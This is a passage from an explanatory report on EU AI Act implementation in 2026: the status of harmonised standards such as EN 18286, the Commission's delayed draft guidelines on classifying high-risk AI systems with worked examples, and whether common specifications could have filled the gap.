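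In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, European Ombudsman Anjinho accepted that the Commission had clarified how it monitors the work, but pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. Anjinho asked for a meeting by mid-June to find out whether the Commission had any legal means of requiring the standards bodies to be more open.

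The decision came on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, would review the substance of the standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. Anjinho still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more transparent, and made a series of suggestions. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced the outcome two days later.

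The Ombudsman cannot force the Commission to follow such suggestions. The Commission could act on them through its proposed regulation on European standardisation, which would replace the one from 2012, as Adach (2026) reported in October in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*. The Parliament and the Council can also use the new law to require that minutes and affiliations be made public.

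## Which standards were finished by December 2026?

According to European Parliament Research, CEN and CENELEC had finished only one of the ordered standards by late October 2026: EN 18286, on quality management. That was probably still true in early December.

Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a July data sheet from Luxembourg's official standards portal, covers the individual drafts in more detail. The table below starts from that sheet and adds information from other sources. The prefix "pr" before a number marks a draft.

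| Number | Subject | Article of the Act | Stage | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17, part of 11 | Published in July 2026 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | In development | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | In development | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | In development | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | In development | Q4 2026 |
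| Formerly prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | Not on the July sheet | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft in circulation by July 2026 | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development; no complete working draft in December 2025 | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets | 10 | In development | Q4 2026 |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development; new editorial team in late 2025 | Q4 2026 |
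| ISO/IEC 24970 | Logging | 12 | In development at international level | Q4 2026 |

The last column repeats itself because CEN and CENELEC set a single target for the whole programme, not a forecast for each draft.

The numbering of prEN 18229 has changed, so older descriptions of it are misleading. In 2025 Portail Qualité showed two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. By July 2026 logging, transparency and human oversight each had their own part, and 18229-2 covered transparency. Slides from *EN 18286*, a webinar by BSI, the British standards body, still used the old numbering that month (Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli, 2026).

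The July sheet lists no general draft on accuracy and robustness, though it lists narrower projects on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision and language-processing software. The sheet covers only "major" projects, so the omission does not prove that JTC 21 dropped the work, and the Commission's order still includes both subjects. Most providers would use a general standard for Article 15 to measure whether their system is accurate enough, but in mid-2026 that standard was the hardest to locate.

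Cybersecurity had moved further. The catalogue entry *prEN 18282* (iTeh Standards, 2026) lists a Slovenian edition of the draft dated 1 July 2026. CEN had sent the quality management draft out for enquiry in October 2025, and the Slovenian edition of the same text was dated 1 January 2026. If the same lag applies, the cybersecurity draft went out for enquiry in spring 2026, after the rewrite prompted by the Commission's criticism.

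According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, the draft standard on risk management requires providers to identify hazards, estimate and evaluate the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, control them, and monitor whether the controls work. Providers must also set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable. Even with a finished standard, a company selling CV-screening software would therefore have to set its own limit, but it would know which steps to follow and what an authority would expect to see.

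JTC 21 has published 18 documents and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité. The published documents include technical reports, which set no requirements, and EN 18274, a standard on the skills of AI ethicists that the Commission did not order. By July, the committee had finished EN 18274 but none of the standards the Commission had ordered on risk, data or human oversight.

### The late-2026 target

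EN 18286 comfortably met the target of the fourth quarter of 2026. Almost the whole set of standards was still unfinished in late October, so the programme as a whole had effectively missed its target by early December, although the quarter had not yet ended.

After a standard is published, the Commission still has to cite it, which took about twelve weeks for EN 18286. At that pace, if CEN and CENELEC published another standard on 31 December 2026, the Commission would cite it in late March 2027. Providers of Annex III systems would then have a little over eight months before the rules apply on 2 December 2027.

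Virkkunen said in November 2025 that standards must be ready a year before the rules they support. One standard was ready by 2 December 2026, a year before the new date for the high-risk rules.

### The dates of EN 18286

Sources give at least four different months for the completion of EN 18286, mostly because they mean different steps:

- **11 June 2026:** the formal vote closed, according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry for the standard. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) accordingly dates the approval to June.
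- **12 July:** CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. This is probably the formal ratification that follows a successful vote.
- **Between 21 and 24 July:** CEN and CENELEC published it. The BSI slides of 21 July still describe it as unpublished, while BSI's *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026) announced the publication on 24 July. CEN-CENELEC's own announcement followed on 30 July.
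- **14 October:** the Commission cited it in the Official Journal through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026), an article on a Spanish engineering portal, adds that the Commission announced the citation on 19 October. European Parliament Research's statement that the standard "was published in October 2026" must refer to the citation. The catalogue entry gives another publication date, 4 August. National standards bodies issue their own editions of a European standard, so sale dates can differ by country.

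By coincidence, the EU published the law postponing the high-risk rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July as well. The first of the missing standards became official within days of the delay they had caused.

Only the October date changed anyone's legal position. In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* correctly called the text "the first harmonized European standard" for the Act, but for almost three months a company could buy and follow the standard without gaining a presumption of conformity.

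EN 18286 also went through a formal vote, although the emergency measures of October 2025 allowed CEN and CENELEC to skip that step. Holding the vote meant that JTC 21 could change the text after the enquiry, which it did. The chapter on designing and building the product had seven subsections in the enquiry draft, while the BSI slides refer to at least nine. The process took exactly a year from the working group's agreement on the text to citation.

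If a draft still in progress also takes a year to go from agreed text to citation, its text would need to be agreed by about the start of December 2026 for it to be cited on the day the Annex III rules begin. Skipping the formal vote would save some time, but the drafts on bias or datasets may well take longer than EN 18286, which had unanimous support in its working group and adapted a well-established type of standard.

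### What EN 18286 requires

The CEN catalogue entry includes the opening part and full table of contents of the October 2025 enquiry draft, which show how the standard turns Article 17 into tasks. The published version differs in places in its wording and numbering.

In the draft of EN 18286, "quality" means fulfilling the legal requirements, including the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. In ISO 9001, the general international standard for quality management, it includes meeting customers' expectations. CV-screening software that satisfies employers but unlawfully disadvantages older applicants would therefore be of poor quality under EN 18286.

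The provider begins by working out which legal requirements apply to its systems, and reviews them regularly. It decides which AI systems the quality management system covers. Then it writes a compliance strategy with at least five parts:

1. how it will meet the requirements for the quality management system itself;
2. how each AI system will meet the Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity;
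3. how it will monitor systems after sale;
4. how it will deal with serious incidents;
5. how it will manage data.

For each technical requirement, the provider must choose how to show compliance. Under the draft, providers can use cited harmonised standards, common specifications, other standards, and other technical solutions, alone or in combination. In one of the draft's examples, a maker of AI fall detectors uses a method developed in-house, based on a thorough risk assessment of that use.

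According to the draft, this freedom is possible because the law's essential requirements are written so that they can support an assessment "even in the absence of harmonized standards". That is a general principle of EU product law more than a finding about AI, and it does not make the assessment easy or cheap. But it is in tension with a Commission official's remark in November 2025 that there was "no plan B" other than standards. Under the first standard to come out of the Commission's order, providers have to plan an alternative for every requirement that has no cited standard, which in late 2026 was nearly all of them.

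The remaining chapters cover the organisation and the product. Senior managers must set a quality policy and assign responsibilities, and the provider needs enough resources and competent staff. It must have procedures for design, testing, data, technical documentation, suppliers and later changes to the system. Once the system is in use, the provider must monitor it, report serious incidents and correct faults.

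Fundamental rights get more attention here than in a typical quality standard. When judging how severe a harm to someone's rights could be, a provider considers its scale, whether it is reversible, and whether it affects children or other people at particular risk. To check its safeguards, the provider can consult affected people or their representatives, test the system in real conditions, or ask independent experts to review it. An annex describes how to run these consultations, but it is informative, so providers don't have to follow it.

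Under the draft, a provider can adapt the quality management system to its size. A medical device maker can also build the new requirements into the one it already runs under ISO 13485, the standard for that industry.

For the CV-screening company, much of this means putting ordinary management practices in writing. It would name the person responsible for compliance, document how it tests each new version, and decide in advance who informs the authorities if the software is found to discriminate. A company that already works carefully would mainly have to produce evidence that it does.

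### How it differs from ISO/IEC 42001

Many AI companies already know ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard that the Commission had found unsuitable for Article 17. According to Naderi and colleagues, it overlaps heavily with EN 18286 on leadership, planning, staff, documents and internal reviews. But an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines whether the organisation governs its AI responsibly, while an EN 18286 auditor examines whether the provider's procedures keep each of its AI systems in line with the Act, from design to retirement.

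Their comparison with Article 17 shows where ISO/IEC 42001 falls short:

| Article 17 element | ISO/IEC 42001 | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy for complying with the Act | Not covered | Required |
| Design and testing of each system | Requirements for the general process; the organisation selects its controls | Requirements for each system |
| Data management | Controls that the organisation may select | Required procedures |
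| Monitoring after sale | Evaluation of the organisation's performance | Monitoring of the systems in use |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not covered | Required |
| Communication with authorities | Not covered | Required |

The gaps make sense because ISO wrote its standard for organisations worldwide, whether or not a product law applies to them. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has most of the management structure for EN 18286 but still needs to add the procedures for individual products.

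BSI sells certification and training for these standards, so it benefits if clients think they need both. One of its slides says that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system will need an outside conformity assessment. That is wrong for nearly all Annex III systems, and deployers do not need an assessment. The comparison of the two standards is more reliable, since it largely matches the contents of the October 2025 draft and the Commission's reasons for ordering a new standard.

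According to the slides, about 47% of the clauses work as written for companies whose AI is not high-risk, and 37% need to be reinterpreted. The remaining 16%, including most of the compliance strategy, lose their meaning because Article 17 does not bind these companies. The provider of the simple CV-formatting tool could use the methods, but a certificate would give little information about its legal position.

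### What the one cited standard covers

EN 18286 reportedly covers Article 17(1), which lists the elements of the quality management system, and part of Article 11(1), on technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC's publicity suggests that the standard covers more than this. Its newsletter says the standard "also addresses measures on risk management, human oversight, data quality, and cybersecurity", and its July announcement says it "changes everything".

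EN 18286 covers those subjects by requiring the provider to have a procedure for each. Naderi and colleagues describe it as a way for the provider to bring together the standards for the individual articles. They state that it is neither a risk management system nor a procedure for assessing a product's conformity. Because the standards for the individual articles are unfinished, the provider has to use its own methods for most of these subjects.

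The draft of EN 18286 took its definitions of risk, harm and severity from the missing risk standard, prEN 18228, which was then a working draft. It also referred readers to the annexes of prEN 18228 for more on fundamental rights. Providers can still use EN 18286 alone, because it does not make any other standard compulsory. But if JTC 21 changes those definitions before finishing prEN 18228, it may have to revise EN 18286 to match.

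It is also legally unclear whether following EN 18286 gives a provider a presumption of conformity for its quality management system, the standard's main subject. The central sentence of Article 40 leaves out Article 17, which contains the quality management requirements. Read literally, that sentence would give the provider a presumption only for some of its technical documentation.

European Parliament Research describes a wider presumption, covering the "corresponding requirements and obligations". The practical difference is probably small, because an authority would struggle to argue that a quality management system is inadequate when it follows a standard that the Commission requested for Article 17, assessed and then cited.

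The larger gap is beyond dispute. EN 18286 gives no presumption for Article 9 or 10, or for Articles 12 to 15. For the CV-screening company, this means:

- **Article 9:** it can show that it has a procedure for managing risks, but not that the remaining risk to applicants is acceptable.
- **Article 10:** it can show who checks the training data, but has no agreed test for whether the data are good enough or too biased.
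- **Articles 12 to 14:** it has to decide for itself which events to log, what employers need to know, and how a recruiter can effectively overrule a score.
- **Article 15:** it still cannot rely on a standard to defend its way of measuring accuracy, or the result of 88 correct decisions in 100.

These articles determine how the software treats applicants. A firm could keep excellent records and still sell a system that unfairly rejects good candidates.

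EN 18286 also does not by itself make the cheaper assessment routes available for biometric systems and some Annex I products. Those routes depend on standards or common specifications for the technical requirements, and EN 18286 addresses only part of Article 11.

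## Why did the Commission miss its own deadline for the high-risk guidelines?

The standards depended on CEN and CENELEC, but the Commission itself had to write the guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Article 6(5) of the AI Act, quoted in Hyperight's *European Commission Misses Legal Deadline for AI Act Classification Guidelines*, set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for the guidelines and a "comprehensive list" of examples. The Commission first had to consult the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The article names no consequence for missing the deadline.

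The Commission had known the deadline since the Act appeared in the Official Journal in July 2024. It missed that deadline and a later one it had set itself, and in May 2026 it published only a draft of the guidelines.

### From the consultation to the draft

The Commission consulted stakeholders in 2025 and collected comments from the member states through the AI Board. On 2 February 2026 a spokesperson said that it was still incorporating "significant feedback" and wanted to publish a draft that month for another round of comments. *Europa heeft weer eens een deadline gemist*, on the Dutch site Recruitment Matters, reproduces the statement from an English-language news report. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act guidance delay raises compliance uncertainty* added that final adoption might slip to spring. Even the new plan therefore fell short of the law, which required the guidelines themselves,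 not a draft, by 2 February.

The Commission then gave up the February target too. CADE's *EU Commission to delay high risk AI guidance* reports that the Commission told the news site Euractiv the guidelines would follow a revised timeline, because officials needed more time to consider substantial feedback from consultations. This time it gave no new date. CADE calls this the second missed deadline, though only the first was set by law.

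The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May, 106 days after the legal deadline. Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that stakeholders had until 23 June to comment.

### Feedback, or less hurry?

The Commission's explanation is probably true but incomplete. The draft has 451 numbered paragraphs, and the part on Annex III takes up about 147 pages, with examples for many different uses. Incorporating comments from stakeholders and governments into a text that long takes time.

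But this doesn't explain why officials were still doing that work in February. The Commission chose when to hold the consultation, and so how much time it would have to go through the replies. It also knew how much feedback it had received when it promised a draft within four weeks. The draft came more than eleven weeks after the end of February, and the Commission gave the same reason for the second delay as for the first.

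The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also mentions member states' trouble appointing enforcement authorities. That was one of the Commission's reasons for postponing the rules, but it's hard to see how it could have delayed the guidelines, which the Commission writes itself.

A better explanation is that the proposed postponement had made the guidelines less urgent. From 19 November 2025, the Commission was asking lawmakers to delay the rules that the guidelines explain. If they agreed, no provider would need the guidelines by August 2026. Nikolay came close to saying this in January, when she told the Parliament that the Commission had given itself more time for guidelines as well as standards.

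The timetable in May supports this explanation. On 19 May the Annex III rules were still legally due to apply on 2 August, because the Parliament and the Council had not yet adopted the amendment. The consultation closed 40 days before that date, and in that time the Commission would have had to read the comments, go back to the AI Board and adopt a final text, leaving providers almost no time to use it. The schedule made sense only if the postponement was coming. The Commission's draft already described the old dates as "now postponed with the AI Omnibus", more than nine weeks before the amendment was published in the Official Journal.

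This is better evidence about May than about February. In February the Commission could not be sure that lawmakers would adopt the postponement before August, and if they hadn't, the rules would have started to apply without final guidelines. Relying on the postponement then would have been risky, which makes it more likely that the drafting really was behind schedule.

The law was also changing. Lawmakers ended up rewriting the definition of "safety component", a central term for Annex I systems, and the Commission had some reason to wait for that. But the Annex III part of the guidelines, by far the longest, barely depends on the definition, and it covers the systems whose rules were due first. The Commission eventually published the draft as three separate documents, so it could have released the Annex III part earlier.

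Most likely, the work was already behind schedule by the winter, and the proposed postponement made further delay much less serious. The evidence does not prove that the postponement caused the guidelines to be late.

### How the draft classifies a system

The three documents cover general principles, Annex I and Annex III. Together they take a provider through these questions:

1. Is the product an AI system as the Act defines it?
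2. What is its intended purpose?
3. Is it a safety component of a product under an Annex I law, or such a product itself, and does that law require an outside assessment? If so, it is high-risk.
4. Does its purpose match a use listed in Annex III? If so, it is high-risk unless an exemption applies.
5. Does it meet one of the four conditions for an exemption in Article 6(3)?
6. Does it profile people? If so, it loses the exemption.

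Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. This gives providers a good deal of control over the classification, which the European Commission tries to limit. Ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service doesn't help a provider whose marketing promotes them. If a provider presents its system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, the Commission treats those uses as part of the intended purpose.

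That last rule could apply widely. A company that advertises an AI assistant for "all office work" might unintentionally put a high-risk recruitment tool on the market. The rule also fits awkwardly with the Act, which separates a system's intended purpose from its "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Under the draft, a use can count as intended partly because it is foreseeable.

Having a person approve the output does not by itself change an AI system's risk class. The European Commission points out that human oversight is one of the duties for high-risk systems, so it can't also exempt a system from those duties. Human approval matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor, such as tidying up work that someone has already finished.

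### Safety components: the gas boiler

An AI system can be a safety component either because its purpose is to prevent or reduce danger or because its failure would put people or property in danger.

The European Commission uses household gas appliances to show the difference. An AI system that adjusts a boiler's combustion to save fuel does not qualify by its purpose, because saving fuel is not a safety function. But it does qualify if a fault could lead to carbon monoxide, a fire or an explosion. An AI system that only learns when the household wants heating does not qualify if the worst result of a fault is a cold room or a higher bill.

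The boiler software is high-risk only if it also meets the second condition, that the law on gas appliances requires an outside assessment. The Commission considers the product high-risk even if the manufacturer may skip this assessment because it follows harmonised standards. Otherwise, a manufacturer could change its product's legal class by choosing a different procedure.

Under this test, most smart thermostats, washing machines and televisions stay outside the class, as does a connected toy that recommends music. A lift's door software falls inside it, even if the provider intends the software to save time, because the doors could injure someone if it fails.

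### What the 2026 amendment changed

Seven weeks after the draft appeared, lawmakers signed the amendment that rewrote the definition behind this test. According to its recitals, the old definition was not clear enough for providers to tell whether they had a safety component, and it risked making too many systems high-risk. Lawmakers thus used the Act itself to settle a question they had earlier left to the guidelines.

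Most of the Commission's explanation still applies because the new law follows it closely. The draft and the amendment's recital on safety functions share several sentences almost word for word. This could mean that the Commission wrote the draft with the negotiators' text at hand, or that the negotiators borrowed from the Commission.

| Point | Draft of May 2026 | Amended Act |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | The purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property | The same, now part of the definition |
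| Convenience, efficiency and similar aims | Not safety functions | Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of these aims are not safety components |
| Failure of such a system | Makes it a safety component if failure "could endanger" people or property | Makes it a safety component if failure "would endanger health and safety" |
| Outside assessment required only for other risks, such as radio interference | Such risks fall outside the idea of a safety component | Such an assessment does not meet the second condition |
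| Machinery | Appears among the examples with no special treatment | High-risk duties come through the machinery law instead |

The rows on machinery and radio interference need easy corrections. For example, the robot in the draft's example, which stops when someone enters its work area, still illustrates a safety function, but its manufacturer will have to find its AI duties in the machinery law.

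The wording on failure is harder. The draft uses both "could" and "would", and says that a purely theoretical possibility of danger is not enough. A manufacturer could still argue that "would endanger" requires a higher likelihood of harm than the draft's lift example, in which a malfunction "could cause injury". The final guidelines need to say how likely the harm must be.

Another problem is that the amended definition still covers damage to property, but the new paragraph that brings convenience systems back into the class mentions only health and safety. Suppose a fault in an AI feature meant only for convenience could flood an empty house. The feature seems to be a safety component under the definition, but the new paragraphs can be read to exclude it. Lawmakers may not have intended this gap, but a manufacturer would want to know the Commission's view.

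The law firm Arthur Cox noted that, under the draft, only the AI Act's definition of a safety component applies, regardless of how product laws define the term. The amendment does not change this, so a company selling into several sectors at least has a single test.

### Annex III and its exemption

For stand-alone systems, the provider compares the intended purpose with the uses listed in Annex III. The list is closed, so a system that affects people's lives in some unlisted way is not high-risk under this route. If the purpose does match, the provider can still claim an exemption under Article 6(3), provided that the system does one of these things:

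- **It performs a narrow procedural task**, such as converting files, sorting documents into fixed categories or finding duplicates.
- **It improves the result of finished human work**, for example the style of a text, without changing the substance.
- **It looks for patterns or deviations in past decisions**, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
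- **It prepares for an assessment**, for example by indexing files or finding the relevant legal provisions.

A system only has to fit one of the four exceptions, and the provider doesn't have to show separately that the risk is low. But the European Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, because the rules they depart from protect fundamental rights. In all four cases, the system must not materially influence the decision. Scoring or ranking people counts as material influence, and so does marking some of the documents in a file as "less useful", since the official may then never look at them.

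Profiling, which rules out the exemption, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it does not always involve a judgement about them.

Profiling keeps a tool high-risk even when the person profiled isn't the one the decision is about. The Commission describes two tools that look for inconsistencies in a company's hiring. One analyses only anonymised records of past decisions and is exempt. The other also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conducted the interviews. This counts as profiling, so the tool stays high-risk even though it doesn't assess applicants.

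A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting a system into harmless parts. If several parts together influence a decision about someone, the Commission assesses them as one system. It treats AI agents that work together the same way.

A provider decides for itself whether its system is exempt. Before selling the system, it must write down its reasons, including which condition it relies on and why the system does not profile anyone, and register the system in an EU database. The 2026 amendment shortened the database entry but still requires one. National authorities can check the reasoning and fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

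### An example from hiring

One of the draft's examples is a tool that compares CVs with a job description, gives each applicant a score and shows recruiters the "top 5 candidates". It goes through the test like this:

1. **Purpose:** the provider sells it to help recruiters choose applicants.
2. **Annex III:** analysing applications and evaluating candidates are both listed uses.
3. **Human role:** recruiters may overrule the ranking, but it is still a main input to their decision.
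4. **Exemption:** none applies, because the tool evaluates applicants and so influences who gets an interview.

The Commission's answer for this example rests on the tool's influence, though profiling would lead to the same result.

The draft is more useful for the simple CV-formatting tool, whose provider previously had to guess whether the tool was exempt. The European Commission says that converting file formats, or sorting degrees into standard categories without judging them, can count as a preparatory task, so the tool has a good claim to the exemption.

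If the tool also flags missing qualifications, whether it is high-risk depends on what the flag means. The draft exempts a system that checks an applicant's professional licence against an official register, reports only "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and leaves any problem to staff. In a migration example, it also accepts a tool that spots incomplete forms. But a system that assesses how well someone's experience fits the selection criteria is high-risk. So a tool that notes a missing certificate is probably exempt, while one that reports "not enough experience" probably is not. In either case, a flag that automatically moves an application to the bottom of the list would be hard to defend as exempt.

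Whether a tool is high-risk also depends on who controls it. Software that ranks vacancies for a jobseeker and shows the result to nobody else falls outside the listed use. Similar software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to match jobseekers with vacancies, because the agency's staff may rely on it to decide which jobseekers to put forward.

The examples in the draft still need editing. One exempts a searchable database of CVs as a "narrow procedural task" but cites the point of Article 6(3) that covers preparatory tasks. The slip is small, but a provider has to record which condition it is using and might well copy the wrong one.

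### An example from the courts

Annex III also lists systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. Whether a system is covered again depends on who uses it. A lawyer's research tool is not covered because the lawyer works for a client, but a tool used by a court-appointed expert may be, since the expert can be acting on the court's behalf.

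The European Commission classifies a judge's research tool by whether it only finds sources or also reasons about them. A system that searches a database by keyword or area of law is a search engine and is not high-risk. If the system reads the facts of the case, picks out precedents and suggests how they apply, it is high-risk because it takes part in the judge's central task, and its influence on the decision rules out an exemption.

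Another example shows why the Commission looks at combined systems. A court handles many nearly identical claims with software that does three jobs:

1. It extracts the facts from each claim and groups similar claims.
2. It searches earlier decisions for similar cases and patterns of reasoning.
3. It suggests passages for the judgment, based on how those cases ended.

The whole system is high-risk. A product that did only the first job could be exempt as preparatory, but a provider that sells all three together can't claim the exemption for the first.

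The draft is least clear about summaries. In its general explanation, the Commission lists identifying the relevant legal aspects and summarising the text among the signs that a system is probably high-risk. But it later exempts a public case-law database that accepts questions in ordinary language and summarises both the decisions and the search results. The Commission may have meant to distinguish a database that summarises published law for everyone from a system that works on a particular case. However, a judge could type the facts of a pending case into the database and get a summary of the decisions that seem to fit.

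Under the Commission's general rule, a system's class depends on its intended purpose, not on how a judge uses it. The provider's description of the database is therefore very important. In the final guidelines, the Commission could clarify whether a provider has to exclude questions about pending cases, and whether a warning to users would be enough.

### Still a draft in December 2026

The Commission appears not to have adopted the final guidelines by early December 2026, ten months after the deadline. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still lists them as a draft in an overview that already gives the new dates for the high-risk rules. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded says adoption is scheduled for the end of 2026, but this is weak evidence because the newsletter also says the consultation ended on 23 July, a month later than the date Duball gives.

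The Commission is still late under the current law because the amendment left the deadline in Article 6(5) at 2 February 2026. The amendment did give the Commission until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale.

It is debatable whether the draft contains the "comprehensive list" that the law requires. The European Commission says that its examples "strive to cover all areas and use cases" but are not exhaustive. That seems a fair reading of the requirement for Annex III, since no list could include every product. The Annex I part is much less detailed. The Commission says that an exhaustive list is not feasible there, offers a general method with a few examples, and leaves open whether more detailed sector guidance will follow. A medical device manufacturer, for instance, gets the method but hardly any examples from its own field.

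For Annex III providers, the postponement has so far more than made up for the lost time. Under the original timetable, they would have had the guidelines six months before the rules applied. If the Commission adopts the final version at the end of 2026, they will have eleven months. They would have less than the original six months only if the Commission adopted it after 2 June 2027.

They can also use the draft now. Waiting would gain them little, because even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative reading of Article 6. The provider of the CV-formatting tool can already record its reasons based on the draft, though it will have to check them again when the final text appears. A manufacturer with a possible safety component will probably have to change more.

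## Could common specifications or other guidance have filled the gap?

In November 2025, Virkkunen named "specifications" among the missing tools, referring to common specifications, the Commission's own substitute for standards under Article 41. The Commission had no plan to write any. Five weeks earlier, Bertuzzi (2025) had reported in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays* that the Commission was not considering them for high-risk systems. Officials had told EU lawmakers that they lacked the time and resources to write them.

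Recital 40 of the European Union's 2026 amendment nevertheless gives the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as a reason for the new dates. "Delayed" does not fit common specifications well, because they were optional rules with no due date and only the Commission could have started work on them.

### The conditions in Article 41

According to the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the Commission can adopt common specifications only if it has requested standards and the request has failed in at least one of four ways. There must also be no cited standard for the requirements in question, and none expected "within a reasonable period".

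| Condition | November 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Commission has requested standards | Met | Met |
| Failure: no standards body accepted the request | Not met | Not met |
| Failure: the standards bodies missed the deadline | Met since the end of August 2025 | Met |
| Failure: the standards do too little for fundamental rights | Too early to judge | Too early to judge for the unfinished standards |
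| Failure: the standards do not comply with the request | Too early to judge | Too early to judge for the unfinished standards |
| No cited standard covers the requirements | Met | Met, except for part of Article 11 |
| No citation is expected within a reasonable period | Probably met | Doubtful |

Only one of these failures is required, and the missed deadline was one. The last condition is harder to apply because Article 41 does not define a "reasonable period", but the Commission had a good case in November 2025 that it was met. CEN and CENELEC were aiming for the fourth quarter of 2026, so citation was unlikely before early 2027. The Annex III rules were due to apply in August 2026, so providers would have spent months under them without a cited standard.

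The postponement weakened the case for using this fallback, because waiting for a citation in the first half of 2027 looks reasonable when the rules don't start until December 2027.

The case for common specifications could become stronger again. In January 2026, CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards* said several standards could arrive as late as April 2027. If the Commission then took twelve weeks to cite them, as it did with EN 18286, providers would have four to five months before the Annex III rules apply. If the drafts on bias or datasets slipped further, the Commission could argue that it needed common specifications for those subjects.

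The citation of EN 18286, the first standard to be finished, makes little difference to whether common specifications could be used. For high-risk systems, Article 41 allows them only for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, so they were never available for quality management under Article 17, the standard's main subject. Although a strict reader might object that EN 18286 also covers part of Article 11, it makes more sense to test the condition that no cited standard exists one requirement at a time, because when the Commission cites a standard, it has to repeal only the parts of a common specification that cover the same requirements.

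The 2026 amendment left Article 41 unchanged, though it changed the articles on either side. The amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems. Article 41 is in Section 5, which has applied since 2 August 2026.

That starting date did not have to stop the Commission from preparing earlier. In December 2025, a committee of member states was already considering the Commission's draft rules on regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments for AI), even though the article those rules were based on was also not due to apply until August 2026.

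The amendment gave common specifications one new use. The machinery law will set out machinery makers' AI duties, but until it has its own standards or common specifications, makers may rely on those under the AI Act.

### What a common specification would have done

Bertuzzi calls common specifications "mandatory" and CADE calls them "binding", which is only partly right, since a provider may justify an equivalent solution instead.

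The presumption of conformity from a common specification might not last long, since the Commission must repeal the specification once it cites a standard covering the same requirements. Suppose the Commission had adopted a specification on accuracy in early 2027, and the company selling CV-screening software had built its tests around it. If the Commission then cited JTC 21's standard that autumn, the company would have to check its tests against the standard shortly before the rules applied. Article 41 provides no transition period, though the Commission could presumably set one when it repeals the specification.

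Adopting a common specification also takes several steps. The Commission first tells the member states' committee on standards that it considers the conditions met. It then consults the Act's Advisory Forum, a body of outside stakeholders, while drafting the specification, and a committee of member states votes on the draft. A government that later finds the specification inadequate must explain why to the Commission, which can amend it.

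### For and against using them

*Common Specifications*, a policy brief by Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium), discusses the use of common specifications in EU product law generally. Without standards, companies often have to pay for an outside assessment, and common specifications can spare them that cost. Ten product laws already provide for them, and the Commission proposed adding them to sixteen more at about the time it declined to use them for AI.

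The Swedish agency wants to keep common specifications for exceptional cases, and raises several objections:

- **Openness:** it is unclear who would draft them, and whether small firms and consumer groups would have the same say as in a standards committee.
- **International trade:** World Trade Organization rules call for technical regulations based on international standards, and rules written in Brussels might depart from these.
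- **Copyright:** if the Commission copied text from the international bodies ISO and IEC, it might not be able to publish it freely. The two bodies are in a legal dispute with the Commission over public access, and the Commission has received no harmonised standards based on their texts since March 2024.

The copyright problem could affect the AI Act's rules on logging, since JTC 21 left the logging standard to the international bodies. The objection about openness is weaker for the AI Act. Kommerskollegium directs much of it at the Commission's newer proposals, which do not clearly require the Commission to try standards first. Article 41 of the Act does require this, along with a consultation and a vote. CEN and CENELEC had also just handed six of their own drafts to a small group.

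A lack of experts was probably the biggest obstacle. A common specification on bias would have had to settle how to measure bias, which JTC 21 had not managed in two and a half years. The Commission would have needed many of the same experts, and taking them from the committee could have delayed the standards further.

But the Commission could have written a partial set of common specifications, starting with subjects that need less new research, such as the instructions that providers give to deployers. A partial set would not have made products eligible for the cheaper assessment routes, which require standards or common specifications for all the requirements. Most Annex III providers would still have benefited, because they assess their own systems anyway.

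The officials' point about time was fair under the original timetable, which left eleven months between the missed deadline and the start of the rules. It became much weaker once the Commission proposed new dates, since December 2027 was two years away. But by then the standards had a chance of being ready in time, and the legal case for a substitute was weaker.

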